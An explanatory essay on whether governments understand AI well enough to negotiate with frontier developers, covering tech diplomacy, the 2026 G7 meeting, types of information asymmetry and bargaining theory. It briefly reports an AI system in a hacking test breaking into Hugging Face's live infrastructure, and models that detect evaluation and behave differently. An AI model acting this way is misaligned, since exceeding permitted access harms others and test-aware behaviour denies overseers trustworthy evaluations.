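# Whether Governments Know Enough to Negotiate with AI Companies

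## What it means for a company to negotiate with a government

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because their artificial intelligence models are at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. As with other private firms, governments tax them, regulate them and punish them when they break the rules. But governments also want things from them, such as access to new models, warnings about dangerous ones, or an explanation of what is going on. When a government needs something that a company can refuse, the two are bargaining, and it matters how well the government understands what it is bargaining over.

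Many people think governments understand AI poorly. The cyber policy scholar Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so sudden jumps in capability may catch governments unprepared. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman go further and would include the companies in governing AI. How serious the concern is depends on what a government is trying to do with a company and what exactly the government does not know.

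### Ruler, customer, pupil, counterpart

A government acts as a ruler when it gives an order that a company must obey. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the security concern behind the order did not justify it, but took both models offline anyway (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026).

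As a customer, a government has to offer something in return, but it can attach conditions. Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, counts US federal agencies among the largest buyers of AI for defence, health care and infrastructure. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing unit in 2023, wants agencies to demand evidence with every system they buy, showing which constraints were checked, how they were checked, and how much uncertainty remains. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract.

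Sometimes officials mainly want companies to teach them. Before the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, leaders had expressed interest in learning about the latest technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). John Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) states that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, had shocked them all. Relying on companies for instruction puts officials in a weak bargaining position, because the companies choose what to teach them.

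A counterpart is a party that a government must bargain with because it holds something the government needs. This relation can coexist with the others, since a government may buy from a company and also give it orders. A company can also be the subject of its home government and the counterpart of foreign ones, which is roughly the position of American AI companies.

### Denmark's ambassador

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry. It chose Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who had served in Afghanistan and Kosovo, and based him in Silicon Valley. In *The TechPlomacy Approach*, the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador says one reason for the post is that the power of the big technology firms now matches or surpasses that of nation states. It adds that policy-makers find it ever harder to keep up with new technologies.

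Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017) compared Denmark's yearly output of about $310 billion with Facebook's market value of $437 billion. The comparison is loose, because it sets one year's production against the value of a whole company, but it gives an idea of how large Facebook looked to the Danish government.

Not all the companies saw it that way. Klynge needed nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the biggest firms, according to the New York Times profile *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (2019). He expected a frank talk about taxes, cybersecurity and misinformation, but got a tour of the headquarters. The executive turned up late, complained about European regulation, said there was no time for the meeting and left. Then he called Klynge back to give him a bag with a company T-shirt and cap. "In the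 beginning we were playing nice," Klynge told the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper.

The post was still useful. When companies denied it access, Klynge's team of about 11 talked to junior staff, former employees and smaller competitors, and reported what it learned to Denmark in diplomatic cables. After a terrorist murdered a Danish citizen in Morocco, Klynge quickly reached people at Facebook and Google to get the video of the killing removed. Denmark also has a say in European Union rules, which gives it more influence than its population of 5.8 million would suggest.

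*Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) counts more than two dozen countries that have since appointed technology diplomats of some kind. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists AI governance among the Danish post's daily topics. Some critics object that such posts treat corporations as the equals of sovereign states. *Techplomacy*, a study of the Danish and French ambassadors, raises the related question of whether these posts move world politics towards an order set by private firms.

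### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies in the French resort of Evian. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei sat next to the host, President Macron of France. Altman also met one-to-one with many of the heads of state, who repeatedly told him that they wanted the AI companies as dependable partners. According to Kirton, company bosses had joined a formal G7 session once before, when internet executives came to Deauville in 2011.

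The other governments wanted access to advanced American models. According to Gabriel Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), the leaders met five days after the US order against Anthropic and discussed a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", either countries or companies. Macron had already discussed options with Amodei directly, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The executives also had requests. Altman called for an international forum to set standards for testing AI, and Hassabis called for a standards body under American leadership.

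AI companies still seem to lack the independence of a state, although Axios concluded that they "are now the equivalent of nation-states". That same week, Amodei could talk to Macron about access but could not grant it without Washington. Altman stood to gain from being treated as the leaders' equal, but he told them "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and acknowledged that American law governs OpenAI. France therefore had two counterparts at Evian, the company that had the models and the American government, which could switch them off.

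Raphaël Bitter (2026) records in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also made a more modest agreement to share data, impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models. Governments ask for such things when they suspect that the other side knows more.

### What exactly a government does not know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows relevant facts that the other does not. This is not unique to AI. Bronwyn Howell points out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024) that regulated firms always know far more about their business than their regulators do.

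State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, including its staff, money, tools and legal powers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI policies, gives the lowest mark for resources to a policy that mentions no funding or expertise for its oversight body. The top mark requires protected long-term funding and a plan to recruit, train and keep specialists.

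Negotiating competence is the narrower ability to know what to ask for, judge what the other side offers and check that the other side delivers. A government can have a lot of capacity but little competence. For example, it may have the legal power to shut down a model but employ nobody who can tell whether it should. Competence doesn't guarantee a result either. Klynge came away from the other company with only a cap, even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called him "one of the best-informed people possible" on technology issues.

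The complaint that governments do not understand AI lumps together several different problems, and they have different remedies.

Some of what officials lack is general technical knowledge of how AI systems are built, tested and used, which anyone can acquire by studying or by hiring people who have it. For example, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that regulators need expertise to tell a convincing safety case from a poor one. A safety case is a structured argument with which a developer tries to show that a system is safe enough. An official who can't judge one needs training or a colleague who can.

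Hiring that colleague may take a while. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to fixed government pay scales and long hiring procedures, though it does not treat the talent shortage as unique to government. Developers are trying to hire the same people. But this is the most ordinary kind of ignorance, and governments have dealt with it before in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

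Company-held facts are those only the developer has, such as the results of its own tests, and a government cannot learn them through study. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Tony Rost, 2026) gives an example from a much simpler kind of AI. COMPAS is a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so when the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on its use, the judges could not verify how it worked. Any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the program if given access, but such training would not have helped the judges without a legal right to inspect it.

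For frontier developers, such a right could mean a duty to report specified information. *From Principles to Rules* also raises the possibility of stationing some regulators permanently in the developers' offices. An incident from the summer of 2026 is one reason to consider this. During a test of hacking ability, a system running on OpenAI's models broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it, but OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test. During those five days, a duty to report what the company knew would have produced nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know its test was responsible. Finding out sooner would have required someone there to read the records.

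Shared uncertainty covers what neither side knows. Howell stresses that developers are still discovering what their own systems can do. She borrows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot.

The most awkward current example is that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, so a good test result may reveal little about how the model will act in ordinary use. Rost argues that even full access to a model's training logs and weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) does not solve this. He offers his wider theory, that disclosure works less and less well as AI systems surpass their overseers, as a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated himself. Even if that theory is wrong, a court that can order a company to hand over documents cannot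 obtain an answer that nobody has.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observes that the technical tools for carrying out AI policies are often missing, and proposes a research field to supply them. Progress is uneven across fields. Taylor notes that when an AI system produces a mathematical proof in machine-checkable form, anyone can download and verify it within minutes. Engineering, biotechnology and defence have no equally good way to check an AI system's work.

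A government should not concede much to a company for general knowledge, because it can get that elsewhere. Facts held by the company are worth a substantial concession if the law does not already give the government access to them. A company cannot be certain how its next model will behave, so it cannot offer a government that certainty.

### Talking to specialists and doing their work

If a government sets out to fix the ordinary kind of ignorance, how expert do its people have to become? Bjola and Kornprobst warn that diplomats and software developers may talk past one another unless they share a certain stock of knowledge. But diplomats need far less knowledge to talk with developers than they would need to build a frontier model.

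*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the specialists in a field, from contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the field itself. The first example was Harry Collins himself, a sociologist who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves and found he could talk physics with them. A reviewer in *American Scientist* described interactional expertise as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

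Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone who learns a field only through its language can understand it well enough to make technical judgements as good as those of practitioners, but cannot learn the practice itself this way. They present the strongest version of this claim as a bold conjecture that might be false. They also suspect that this understanding depends on practitioners and decays without regular contact with them. In AI, many practitioners work for the companies with which a government would negotiate.

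In Collins and Evans's best-known case, radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists understood radiation but would not listen to the local farmers, who knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills. Collins and Evans conclude that only one side has to learn the other's language for their knowledge to be combined, but that only this side can then take responsibility for combining it. In AI, if the company's people can talk policy and the government's people cannot talk engineering, the company will be the one that combines the two.

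A negotiator therefore needs at least interactional expertise, but that may not be enough for a regulator. Collins once argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, over whether the physicists understood the noise in their instruments well enough to build the large detectors. Collins was relying on the arguments of a disaffected project scientist, much as an official might rely on a disgruntled AI researcher. He could sustain the conversation, but Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, refer back to that exchange when they say that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not exercise the power that belongs to the responsible professionals.

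A government cannot check a company's claims through talk alone. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Specialists noticed that the wagon under the flask had no wheels and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels might have dug into the ground and made the collision worse, and a rail might have pierced the flask. A government watching a company demonstrate the safety of its own model is in the same position as those viewers unless it employs people who know how to design such a test.

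A regulator therefore needs both kinds of expertise, though not in the same person. Its negotiators have to follow the argument, and it needs other people who can run the tests themselves. Several governments have set up bodies for this sort of work. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, examines frontier models before the public can use them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, monitors companies' compliance with the EU's AI Act.

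## The argument that governments cannot govern AI alone

The best-known case for bargaining with AI companies appeared in August 2023 in the journal Foreign Affairs. Its authors were Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, give an argument that has roughly these steps:

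1. Outside China, a handful of companies control the most advanced AI. They decide what the models can do, who can use them and where.
2. Governments "neither understand nor control AI", and it develops too fast for them to catch up at their usual pace.
3. Rules that leave out the companies in control will fail.
4. So companies should take part in international summits on AI and sign any agreements that result.

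Much of the essay is about how much faster AI develops than regulation. The computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, while the European Union had needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies. Bremmer and Suleyman also give a reason for inviting companies that doesn't depend on governments' ignorance. In the past, governments gave technology companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and governments then reacted harshly. Making the rules together from the start might prevent both.

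Under the proposal, states would keep a final veto, and governments alone would decide some matters. Governments would also have to guard against regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the interests of the companies they govern. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would have seats too, making the body multistakeholder. The essay's model is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum with a similar mix of members. Bremmer (2023), in a video also called *The AI power paradox*, added that the companies would not get equal votes.

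When the essay came out, Suleyman was running Inflection AI, which had just signed voluntary safety pledges alongside six other developers. The essay discloses this. His company could have expected one of the seats he proposed, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The same complaint with a different remedy

Two years earlier, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made much the same complaint in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wrote that technical progress kept surprising governments, which lacked the tools to step in before harm occurred. Facial recognition and deepfakes (convincingly faked videos) had both caught governments off guard. But they concluded that governments should learn to measure AI themselves.

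They thought this was feasible because much of the evidence was public. Researchers published their papers openly and scored their systems on benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can follow. The technologies causing trouble in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade, so a government that had been watching could have prepared for them.

Face recognition shows how a government can assess companies' AI systems. In 2018 the research project Gender Shades showed that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems, found large differences between demographic groups, and published some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. NIST didn't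 have to build a face recognition product or ask the vendors to help write the rules. Gender Shades had itself relied on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work in-house, because staff who work closely with policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need and can also advise other departments. Universities and private contractors could do some of the work, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the main datasets. They worried that a measurement body's results might never reach the people making decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need.

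They also predicted what would happen if governments did not do this:

- Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release AI that harms others, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- The information asymmetry would widen. Releases would take policymakers by surprise, and they would respond with hurried and uninformed laws.
- Others would fill the gap. Most likely, industry would fund bodies that measure what suits its own commercial interests.

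These predictions are hard to score because several governments did set up testing bodies, so the condition was only partly met. The prediction about surprise seems right, given how much Mythos shocked the G7 leaders. People disagree about whether the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was hurried and uninformed rule-making. The London think tank Chatham House finds that technical evaluations are still largely private, apart from the work of a few government institutes. Whittlestone and Clark feared something similar, although they had in mind bodies funded by industry, whereas developers mostly test their own models. Private checking can also be deliberate policy, as in proposals for regulatory markets, where governments license private firms to regulate.

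Whittlestone and Clark's proposal has a large gap. They say explicitly that governments would not seek privileged access to corporate information and would look only at what an ordinary customer can get, so Clark's employer had little to fear from it. A government following this plan could learn a great deal about released products but almost nothing about a model that a developer was still using only internally.

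### Which kind of ignorance the argument needs

The claim that companies control AI does not depend on governments being ignorant about it. A government could understand a model perfectly and still have no control over it. It could also switch off a model it did not understand, which may be roughly what happened in June 2026.

The order against Anthropic counts against Bremmer and Suleyman's forecast that, for at least the next few years, a handful of private businesses would largely determine the path of AI, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, concludes from the order that Europe can lose its access to advanced AI all at once. The forecast holds up better for building new models, where Segal still calls the leading labs indispensable partners for states. It also holds for models that anyone can already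 download, since no order can recall them.

The claim that governments do not understand AI is harder to assess because it could mean that they lack general knowledge about AI, that they lack facts which companies hold, or that governments and companies are both uncertain.

In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, the former newspaper editor Alan Rusbridger gives embarrassing examples of gaps in general knowledge in the US Congress. In 2018 a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money if its product was free, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The same year a congressman challenged the head of Google about something on his iPhone, which Apple makes. A short briefing from an assistant could have prevented both questions. This ignorance is real, but it is a reason to hire better staff rather than to offer companies such as Google a seat at a summit.

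Bremmer and Suleyman give a different explanation, writing that the companies alone understand most of what they are creating because they jealously guard their computing power and algorithms. If that is right, governments mainly lack information that the companies hold, and including the companies in talks does not make them disclose it. A company can attend a summit, sign a declaration and still keep its test results to itself. Hiring more experts would address only the first of three things that Chatham House says regulators lack: the technical expertise to evaluate models independently, the computing power to do it, and the legal authority to compel disclosure.

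Suleyman, who has since become head of Microsoft's AI division, now seems to put more weight on disclosure. In September 2026 he told Fortune that coordination between the labs would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are, as Herrera (2026) reports in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*. Whether a government could require such disclosure is still open.

The essay's qualifier "most of" also matters, because if companies understand only most of what they build, neither they nor governments understand the rest. Giving companies a seat at a summit does not reduce that uncertainty. Research might, and so might measurement like NIST's, which produced the first comparison across the whole industry.

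Another claim is that rules will fail if they leave out the companies in control. This could mean that the rules must *apply* to the companies, which is obviously true, since a rule about frontier AI that exempts frontier developers achieves nothing. It could also mean that the companies must help *write* the rules, which is much less obvious. Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to be both "involved in" and "bound by" rule-making, but most laws, such as speed limits, bind people who had no part in drafting them.

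Companies can help, since their engineers may know that a proposed test is impossible to run or that a definition would miss the models it is meant to cover. A government can learn this by consulting them or calling them as witnesses. A government with the right powers can order a witness to appear and answer, but a company asked to sign an agreement can refuse, which gives it bargaining power. If nobody can enforce the agreement, the company's signature is also only a voluntary pledge, and Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that pledges are no substitute for binding law.

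Ignorance can even be a reason to keep companies out of negotiations for a while, because the less officials know, the less able they are to judge what a company tells them during drafting. Bremmer and Suleyman seem to see the problem, because they also call for an audit system, direct access to the core technology, the talent to use it, and a global scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a common set of facts about the climate. If governments carried out these good ideas, they would know more, and ignorance would no longer be much of a reason to include companies. Some agreements may still not work unless the companies that run the models cooperate, which is a respectable argument for having them at a summit. The argument from ignorance supports hiring, compulsory access and independent experts, preferably before the summit starts.

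### When governments know but do not act

Lack of knowledge may not be the main thing holding governments back. Chatham House says the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it wants to. Out of worry about competitiveness, the French and German governments pressed for the EU AI Act to ask less of foundation models, the general models on which other products are built, and they succeeded. Whether or not that worry was justified, they seem to have understood what foundation models are.

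In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), Bremmer and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, discuss another obstacle to slowing AI down, the race with China. Bremmer and Suleyman had already made this point in their 2023 essay, where they wrote that China and the United States both see AI as a contest only one of them can win, and that few powerful groups wanted to contain it. In *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), Bremmer was still asking why almost nobody is governing AI.

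Better information might change some minds, because a government that knew a model was dangerous would find it harder to ignore the danger. But a well-informed government might still decide that losing the race is worse. Adding the companies to the meeting is unlikely to lead to more caution, since they are racing too.

### Who gave the companies the right to decide

Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, has a more basic objection. In her 2024 book *The Tech Coup*, she argues that technology companies have taken over decisions that belong to democratic governments. In an interview about the book, *Resisting the Tech Coup* (Hendrix, 2024), she asks where companies get the legitimacy to make fundamental decisions on matters such as national security, and who can hold them accountable afterwards. Company leaders answer to shareholders,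 but if a new AI system puts people out of work, the public pays for the retraining and the benefits.

This objection would hold even if the companies understood AI completely and governments understood nothing about it, because knowing how a technology works does not give anyone a mandate to decide what society does with it.

Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies may have no democratic legitimacy, and they defend giving them a seat only on the ground that governance would not work without it. They could add that companies already make many of these decisions alone, so a summit where elected leaders can overrule them would give the public more control than it has now. This is a good reply as long as the veto works. But a minister who does not understand what a clause permits will not know to veto it, so the veto depends on knowledge that, according to the essay, governments lack.

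Schaake also thinks the companies are partly responsible for governments' ignorance. She describes a downward spiral in which public authorities depend on technology companies for vital functions and gradually lose their understanding of how those functions work. Companies can then suggest that governments are "too stupid to understand the technology" and must buy the next product. C4DT's *Book Review*, from a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, highlights her related point that companies warn against regulation while withholding the information that would let outsiders understand them. If that is so, giving companies a role in governing AI because governments are ignorant would reward their secrecy.

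The introduction to the podcast episode *Is Digitisation Killing Democracy?*, on which Schaake was a guest, describes an "intentional and systematic" effort to convince governments that they are not good enough to regulate technology companies. Intent is hard to prove, and Sam Altman gave the leaders at Evian the opposite advice. But the spiral Schaake describes can happen without it, because a ministry that outsources its computer systems for long enough will forget how they work.

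Schaake accepts that ignorance matters. She points out that lawmakers are unlikely to make banning spyware a priority if they have never heard that it can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything and then turn on the microphone. She proposes giving parliaments their own hub of technology experts, much like the legal service most of them already have. In Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…* she complains that lobbyists, rather than independent experts, usually frame the debate. She also wants academics to have more data and computing power, and governments to write tougher conditions into their contracts for buying technology.

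An expert hub would help with general technical knowledge, but it could not find out what a company is hiding unless parliament also gave it the power to do so. It would also take time. Schaake admits that the EU has had trouble hiring for its AI Office, and in 2024 she thought it would take five to ten years to tell whether Europe's digital laws had made a real difference. Bremmer and Suleyman's worry about speed therefore still largely stands.

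The *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech* asks another difficult question about Schaake's argument, which is whether China is the model, since it has done the most to regulate the internet. Schaake does not want its surveillance state. In the Project Syndicate interview, she says China shows that a state can make a huge difference if it chooses to assert itself. That is fair, but China's power over its companies also has sources other than better-informed officials, and democracies would not want to copy all of them.

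### Milk, cars and aircraft

Governments regulate many things that they could not make. In October 2026 Brad Smith of Microsoft said that milk is more regulated than AI (Leong 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*). A food inspector does not need to be able to run a dairy, and nobody thinks dairies should co-sign food safety laws. Schaake uses the example of cars, saying that regulation has often encouraged innovation there. The *Capitalisn't* hosts doubt that this is as clear as she suggests. But even if regulation did slow the car industry down, governments still managed to regulate it without building cars.

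Bremmer and Suleyman anticipated this comparison and say that AI is unlike cars and aeroplanes, which improve gradually and whose worst failures are individual accidents. AI models are easy to copy, most have both civilian and military uses, and the damage they could do has no obvious upper limit. A government can learn from a plane crash and change the rules, but it may not get that chance after a sufficiently bad AI release.

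If they are right, governments should check models before release, act faster than usual, and try to include every country. This doesn't imply that the manufacturer should sign the treaty. If anything, the checks should be more independent of the company that wants to sell the product when a single failure could be catastrophic.

A better reply for their side is that milk inspectors know what they are looking for and have a test for contamination whose results everyone accepts. Many of the dangers of advanced AI have no such test, so a regulator that copied the food inspectors could not check for them. This difference is serious, but the companies have no reliable test either, or at least none that outsiders have reason to trust, which brings us back to Whittlestone and Clark's case for public measurement.

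One of Rusbridger's two examples of poor oversight is the 2008 financial crisis. Beforehand, hardly any British members of parliament understood the derivatives that would bring down the banks, and regulators and the banks' own boards did not understand them either. The expertise was almost entirely inside the firms. But those firms were also the ones out of control, so it is difficult to believe that giving them a larger role in writing the rules would have helped.

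His other case is mass surveillance. Edward Snowden's leak of secret documents in 2013 revealed that most lawmakers in Britain and America did not really understand how their intelligence agencies collected data in bulk. This time the people who understood the technology worked for the state, at GCHQ in Britain and the NSA in America. A government can therefore employ some of the best specialists in the world while the politicians who are supposed to oversee them do not understand their work. The same could happen with an AI testing body if nobody explains its results to ministers.

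### Bremmer changes the picture

All of this assumes that the government and the companies are on opposite sides. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, a sequel published in May, Bremmer (2025) argues that the power of technology companies and the power of the state are fusing, which makes this assumption look doubtful.

He begins with a case where they were still separate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage over occupied Crimea so it could attack Russian ships with sea drones. Musk refused, and even the Pentagon could not persuade him.

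By early 2025 Musk was working inside the US government. He had spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Donald Trump and a Republican Congress, and Trump had put him in charge of an effort to cut the federal government. Bremmer thought the cuts to public expertise might leave the government dependent on private technology firms. He writes that technology bosses could now hire or fire their own regulators and write or erase their own rules. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party controls the companies. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his own summary of the sequel, Bremmer asks whether open societies can survive the fusion of the state and the big technology companies, rather than whether the state can contain the companies, as he had asked before.

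The sequel repeats the claim that only the companies understand most of what their models can do, but it undermines the two safeguards from 2023, a state veto and a warning against capture. These are useful if the officials holding the veto are independent of the companies. If the officials owe their jobs to the companies' owners, the companies are in effect represented on both sides, and it hardly matters whether they also get a seat of their own.

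Bremmer acknowledged that the alliance might not last, and the order against Anthropic suggests that it never covered every company equally. Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, describes a "mutual capture" in which the American state is bound to a few private firms that answer to shareholders. That may be a better description than an alliance, since an administration can depend on AI companies as a group and still take harsh action against one of them.

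Bremmer observes that other governments are increasingly reluctant to act against American technology firms, partly because Washington might retaliate. A French official would face that risk even with complete knowledge of Anthropic's models.

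## How missing information weakens a negotiator

Missing information weakens a negotiator in its own right, even where other obstacles matter more. Economists worked out in the 1980s how to calculate the resulting loss, and a simple example with small, invented numbers shows how.

### One offer for one safety test

Suppose a government wants a company to run a safety test on a new AI model. The test is worth $50 million to the public and would cost the company either $10 million or $40 million. The company knows which, but the government knows only that the two are equally likely. The government makes one offer of payment, and the company runs the test only if the offer covers its cost.

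If the government knew the cost, it would offer exactly that amount. It would gain 40 when the cost is 10, and 10 when the cost is 40, for an average of 25.

If a government does not know whether a company's cost is 10 or 40, the only offers that make sense are 10 and 40. A company that would refuse 10 would also refuse 25, and an offer of 45 pays 5 more than necessary.

| | Cost is 10 | Cost is 40 | Average gain |
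|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 10 | Company accepts, government gains 40 | Company refuses, government gains 0 | 20 |
| Offer 40 | Company accepts, government gains 10 | Company accepts, government gains 10 | 10 |

The government's best offer is 10. With that offer, it expects to gain 20 instead of 25, and half the time it doesn't get the test. This is wasteful because a test that costs 40 and is worth 50 would have left 10 for the two sides to share.

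Asking the company its cost doesn't help, because a company whose cost is 10 would claim that it is 40. If the government believed this and offered 40, the company would keep 30. Economists call that surplus an information rent because the company earns it only by knowing something the government does not.

Missing information hurts a government differently depending on how much it values the test. If the test were worth 100, the government would do better to offer 40, for a certain gain of 60, than to offer 10, for an average gain of 45. It would then always get the test, but with full knowledge its average gain would be 75. The difference of 15 goes to the company, on average, as information rent. A government without this information therefore tends to go without things it values a little and overpay for things it values a lot.

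### What an adviser is worth

Suppose the government hires an adviser who estimates the company's cost and is right 90% of the time. When the adviser reports a cost of 10, the government offers 10. The company accepts nine times out of ten, so the average gain is 36. When the adviser reports 40, the government offers 40 and gains 10 every time. Both reports are equally likely, so the government now expects to gain 23 on average. An adviser who never made mistakes would raise that gain to 25.

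A less accurate adviser may be worth nothing. Advice helps only if it changes the offer, which here means the government must be willing to offer 40 when the adviser reports 40. Offering 40 brings a certain gain of 10, while offering 10 brings a gain of 40 if the adviser is wrong and nothing if the adviser is right. If the adviser is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the government should therefore offer 10 whatever it hears. This means that even an adviser who is right 70% of the time would not change the offer.

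The 75% threshold depends on the numbers in this example, but the example suggests that a small gain in expertise may not increase a government's bargaining power. A ministry could hire several people who know something about AI and still make the same offers as before.

### The power to compel

The example's biggest omission is the law. If the government can order the company to run the test and pays a flat 25 towards it, the test always takes place and the government gains 25, as if it had known the cost. A company whose cost is 40 loses 15 and would have refused if it could.

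A government that can order a test can therefore get it done without knowing what it costs, but it still needs some knowledge. If the test might cost 200, ordering it without knowing the cost could do more harm than good. An official who can't judge a test also can't tell whether the company ran it properly.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's Nobel prize in economics, makes this point more generally. A buyer and a seller each privately value an object at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. To get a better deal, the buyer offers less than the object is worth to them and the seller asks for more, so they trade only when the buyer values it at least 25 more than the seller does. More than 40% of the worthwhile deals fall through,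 although these are the ones with the least to gain. No other bargaining rule can make all the worthwhile deals happen as long as both sides are free to walk away.

Some rules would reach the best outcome for the group as a whole, but only if nobody may opt out. The Academy illustrates the drawback of letting people opt out by comparing English and French villages. English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their open fields much earlier, arguably because only French villages had to agree unanimously.

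The example also favors the government because the government makes the only offer. Armstrong and Sappington (2005) acknowledge in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* that economists usually assume this for technical convenience rather than realism. If the company made the only offer instead, it could ask for 50 and leave the government with nothing.

Real negotiations also repeat. A company that reveals this year that it can test cheaply can expect a lower offer next year, so it may turn down a good deal to protect its reputation for high costs. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The example also assumes that the test is worth 50, but neither side may know the value of a new kind of AI test.

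### Regulating a company whose costs are unknown

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) examines how a regulator should set a monopoly's price without knowing its costs. The company reports its costs, and the regulator uses the report to set the price and a subsidy. The regulator must set them so that the company doesn't make a loss and has no incentive to lie.

The regulator misses nothing by considering only schemes in which the company tells the truth. This follows from a result called the revelation principle, which Myerson and others had proved. Take any scheme, however complicated, and suppose the company games it as well as it can. The regulator could instead announce in advance, "Tell me your true cost and I will give you what you would have got by gaming the scheme." The company then has no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same.

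Armstrong and Sappington explain the result with a company that has only two possible costs. Suppose an electricity company's cost per unit is equally likely to be 10 or 40, and the number of units households buy is 100 minus the price. If the regulator believes a report of 40 and sets the price at 40, households buy 60 units. A company whose true cost is 10 then makes 30 on each unit, or 1,800 in all. To get this company to report its true cost, the regulator has to let it earn at least 1,800 when it does.

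The regulator can shrink this rent by making the false report less attractive. Suppose it answers a report of 40 with a price of 70 and takes back the extra 30 per unit. Households then buy only 30 units, so a company that lies about its cost makes 900 instead of 1,800. The drawback is that if the cost really is 40, households pay more than they should and use too little electricity. The best price after a report of high cost is

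p = c_H + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L)

where c_H and c_L are the high and low costs, φ is the probability that the cost is low, and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of company profit compared with a dollar for households. A regulator that gives no weight to profit sets the price at 70 here. One that counts profit half as much sets it at 55, and one that values both equally leaves it at 40, because it doesn't mind who gets the money.

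The same reasoning applies to AI, with hours of safety testing in place of units of electricity. A government that suspects a company of exaggerating its costs should agree to pay what the company claims, but for fewer hours than it would want if it were sure the claim was true. Exaggerating then earns the company less. A government that signs such a deal should know that it will sometimes get too little testing from a company that was honest.

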